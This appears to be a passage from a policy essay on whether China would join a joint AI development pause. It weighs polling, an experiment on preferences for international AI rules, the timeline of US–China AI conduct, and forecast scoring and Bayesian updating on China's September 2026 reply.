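The results depend heavily on the wording. Respondents strongly favour caution over recklessness, but they divide when caution means falling behind. The 14-point rise comes closest to measuring the effect of the China argument. However, it was reported by a group with a political interest in the result, and people who have just heard one side of an argument often move towards it for a while. Even after the rise, two thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development.

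Americans do care about leading in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 22% thought it unimportant for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar result from 2,000 people. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and 4% trusted it a great deal. This distrust is a forecast about compliance, and someone who shares it can still want an agreement with strict inspections.

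None of these polls compared a pause that included China with one that did not. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer with an experiment on 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented regulations that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

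The public was therefore least attracted to international rules in the two countries that a joint pause needs most. The preference for safety in China was also too weak to be statistically significant. But the hypothetical regulations did not list which countries had signed up, and a treaty between equals differs from "international" rules in general.

The missing experiment would be cheap. A pollster could ask a random half of a sample about an American pause and the other half about a pause by both countries. Reliably detecting a six-point difference, like the one for the carbon tax, would take about 1,070 people in each half. The Change Research survey had enough respondents for this.

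On this evidence, the belief that China will not join probably reduces public support for a pause, perhaps by somewhat more than the six points in the carbon tax experiment. That could matter in a close vote, but it is hard to see how this loss of support could have stopped American pauses, since large majorities already wanted more caution than they were getting. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet he opposed a slowdown, citing China. The belief has probably had most of its effect on officials. Nobody has run experiments on them, although Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did.

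### Does Western conduct harden China?

The West cannot have caused China's basic ambition in AI by refusing to pause. China set out that ambition in its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, six years before the pause letter and five years before the first sweeping American chip controls. The plan's aims, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, included deeper integration of AI with "the economy, society and national defence" and greater "national competitiveness". American technology did help to inspire the plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the Go champion Ke Jie's defeat by an American-owned program in 2017 China's "Sputnik moment". But China was responding to American success, not to a belief that it would never cooperate.

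The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a stronger claim, that Western conduct since 2022 has made China less willing to cooperate. It argues that American policy turned from preventing misuse of AI in general to slowing China in particular, and that the idea of an arms race between the two countries "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". It points to China's restrictions on exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and to Huawei's effort to rebuild the country's chip supply chain. It also notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025 firmly supported winning that race.

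The essay shows that American controls provoked retaliation and gave China more reason to make its own chips. However, China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, and the tariffs of spring 2025 also contributed to the mineral restrictions. The essay does not show that China would have held back its AI development without the controls, so in Merton's terms it shows the new behaviour but not that the original belief was false. Amodei's change of position is evidence about how the belief affects Americans.

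The timing of events gives a rough test. If hostile American conduct made China unwilling to work on shared dangers, its cooperation would probably stop or shrink soon after each episode.

| American conduct | What China did |
|---|---|
| The Speaker of the House visits Taiwan, August 2022 | Suspended climate talks, which resumed that November |
| First sweeping chip controls, October 2022 | Complained to the World Trade Organization; published its Global AI Governance Initiative a year later |
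| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks later |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Suspended nuclear arms control talks in July; agreed in November that humans should control nuclear weapons |
| Ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that July |
| Controls on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Went ahead with the Shenzhen summit |

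China has twice broken off talks on dangers that threaten everyone, both times over Taiwan, and resumed some form of cooperation within months. It has not broken off AI talks over chip controls. This record counts against the strongest version of the claim. But none of the AI commitments in the table required China to give up much, which may be partly why it kept talking. A pause would require it to give up a great deal, and the controls may have made Chinese leaders less willing to do that, even if no statement so far reflects it.

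Chinese writers cite American conduct as a reason for mistrust. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan blamed export controls for stalling joint work on risk, and the Fudan researchers pointed to Anthropic's work for the National Security Agency. An official or scholar who had already decided against cooperation would make the same complaint, since blaming Washington carries no political risk at home. Still, the complaint has been consistent for years and concerns real policies, so it is probably more than an excuse.

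Harsh language has a less certain effect. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cited a study, which he did not name, that found negative portrayals of adversaries make the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against common threats. He noted that the study was about the public, not leaders. If the finding holds, Amodei's language may make Americans less willing to offer a pause, whether or not it offends Beijing, because his essay's audience is mostly Western.

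Falcucci suggested describing the danger as one both countries share, as Cold War arms negotiators did. Xi's call to keep AI under human control would be easy to quote in such a description. But Amodei was also trying to persuade Washington to keep its chip controls, and the case for those depends on describing China as a threat.

American conduct has probably increased what China would demand in return for a pause, since Beijing now wants relief from export controls that did not exist before October 2022. There is little evidence that American conduct made a previously willing China unwilling, because nobody knows how willing China was beforehand.

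### Did the belief prevent an offer?

The two governments' published accounts show no offer of a joint pause on equal terms. Someone might have made one if fewer people had expected China to refuse. A small calculation shows how that expectation could prevent an offer, even though a conditional offer is safe.

In the assurance game described earlier, a joint pause was worth 4 and a joint race 2. If *p* is the chance that China accepts and keeps its word, a conditional offer is worth 2 + 2*p*, minus its drawbacks, which include the use of officials' time, concessions made to get talks started, and accusations of weakness at home. The offer is worth making only if these drawbacks total less than 2*p*, which is 0.1 if *p* is 5% and 0.6 if *p* is 30%.

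People who think China would almost certainly refuse to join a pause have little reason to find out whether it would, and if they never find out, they have no reason to change their minds. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back is in the same position. A forecast is untested when belief in it can last indefinitely, whether it is true or false.

This could have happened in the United States, but other explanations account for most of what happened there. A government that does not want to pause will not offer to, whatever it thinks of China. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and his science adviser opposed global governance of AI. The Biden administration held talks on AI with China, but it never proposed a pause at home either. Even if both presidents had expected China to accept a pause, they probably would not have proposed one, and that expectation might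 have made Trump less inclined to.

The belief matters more for people who want a pause and must choose where to put their effort. Amodei would accept a pause that included China, but in his December post he favoured a slowdown led by democracies as more realistic. In his case, the forecast did divert effort from making China an offer to a policy that does not need one. Since that policy includes the export controls that China objects to, it may also make a later offer harder for China to accept.

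Chinese forecasts about the United States can be self-fulfilling in the same way. The analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would really slow down. A Chinese official who agreed with him would see no point in proposing a pause, and if the Americans proposed none either, Ma would seem to have been right. Each government could then cite the other's failure to propose a pause as evidence that it didn't want one.

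### Scoring the objection

Forecasters are usually judged by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a joint pause by the end of 2026 a 5% chance would score 0.0025 if none happened, and someone who gave it a 30% chance would score 0.09.

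We can learn almost nothing about China from scores like these, because a joint pause needs both an offer and an acceptance. One forecaster may have thought an offer was certain but given acceptance only a 5% chance. Another may have given an offer a 10% chance and acceptance, if an offer came, a 50% chance. Both would have given a joint pause a 5% chance and received the same score, though the first expected China to refuse and the second expected Washington not to make an offer.

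Numerical forecasts of whether China would accept an equal offer are hard to find. The most prominent dated forecast is Amodei's, from 6 December 2026. The Express Tribune reports that he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low", but the forecast has no number or deadline. People can agree on such wording and still disagree widely about the probability. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues all agreed that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. Speaker Johnson's remark that "China will overlap us" sounds more certain, but it is no easier to score, because it depends on a moratorium that Congress never passed.

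Forecasting platforms have a convention for questions like this. If a question begins "If the United States pauses", and the United States does not pause, they cancel it and nobody gains or loses points. By that rule, none of the three forecasts inside the phrase "China won't" has been resolved:

| Forecast | What would resolve it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China will not follow a Western example | A Western country pauses | Cancelled so far; the weak evidence supports it |
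| China will not sign a joint agreement | The United States makes a serious offer on equal terms | No known offer |
| China will not comply with one that it has signed | An agreement that restricts development, with inspections | No agreement |

The forecast that China would not follow an example has come closest to being tested. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Beijing announced nothing similar, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month. But the American measure was brief and restricted only sales, so China would almost certainly not have copied it even if it were willing to follow a pause in development.

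People who forecast that no pause would happen have been right every time since 2023, and they deserve credit for that. They could fairly say that their opponents have had to keep explaining why a failed proposal wasn't a fair test. But people who claim that China would accept an equal offer have no resolved forecast to support them either.

### Updating on the September reply

In September 2026 many people took the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei's essay as a refusal, but the spokesperson did not mention a pause, so it probably was not one. Even if it was, how much should it have changed anyone's mind about whether China would join a pause on equal terms?

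The answer depends on how likely China was to refuse if it would join a pause on equal terms, and how likely it was to refuse if it would not. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 30% chance that China would join on equal terms. Amodei's call came with demands for tighter export controls on China, so even a government that would accept equal terms would probably have rejected it. Suppose also that a refusal was 80% likely if China would join on equal terms and 95% likely if it would not. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

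The chance that China would join, given the refusal, is then (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 27%. The refusal was only slightly more likely from an unwilling government than from a willing one, so it should lower the estimate by only about three points.

Suppose that an American envoy had privately offered a pause on equal terms, with inspections and relief from the controls, and China had refused. A government willing to join on equal terms would refuse that offer perhaps 20% of the time, because of bad timing or mistrust of the envoy. An unwilling one would refuse 95% of the time. The chance that China would join on equal terms then falls from 30% to 0.06 / 0.725, or about 8%.

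The table repeats the calculation for a sceptic who began at 5% and an optimist who began at 60%. Its last column shows what each should believe if China had accepted the private offer.

| Starting chance that China would join | After the September refusal | After refusing a private, equal offer | After accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 46% |
| 30% | 27% | 8% | 87% |
| 60% | 56% | 24% | 96% |

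September's reply should have barely narrowed the gap between the sceptic and the optimist, from 55 points to 52. A refusal of the private offer would have narrowed it to 23 points. Acceptance would have raised the sceptic's estimate by 41 points, and that of someone who began at 30% by 57. The sceptic would still be slightly doubtful, because an unwilling government sometimes accepts in the hope of cheating.

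On these numbers, about nine independent public refusals would provide as much evidence as one private refusal. Chinese statements on AI are seldom independent, since officials and newspapers repeat the same phrases from the same speeches, so an editorial that echoes the ministry adds very little evidence.

The 80% assumption matters most. Someone who thinks a willing Chinese government would have used the September question to propose better terms might lower it to 50%, which would reduce the estimate from 30% to about 18%. That view is reasonable, since Beijing had an audience and a summit ten days away. But a willing government also had reason to save its terms for the summit, where an American envoy could have asked for them.
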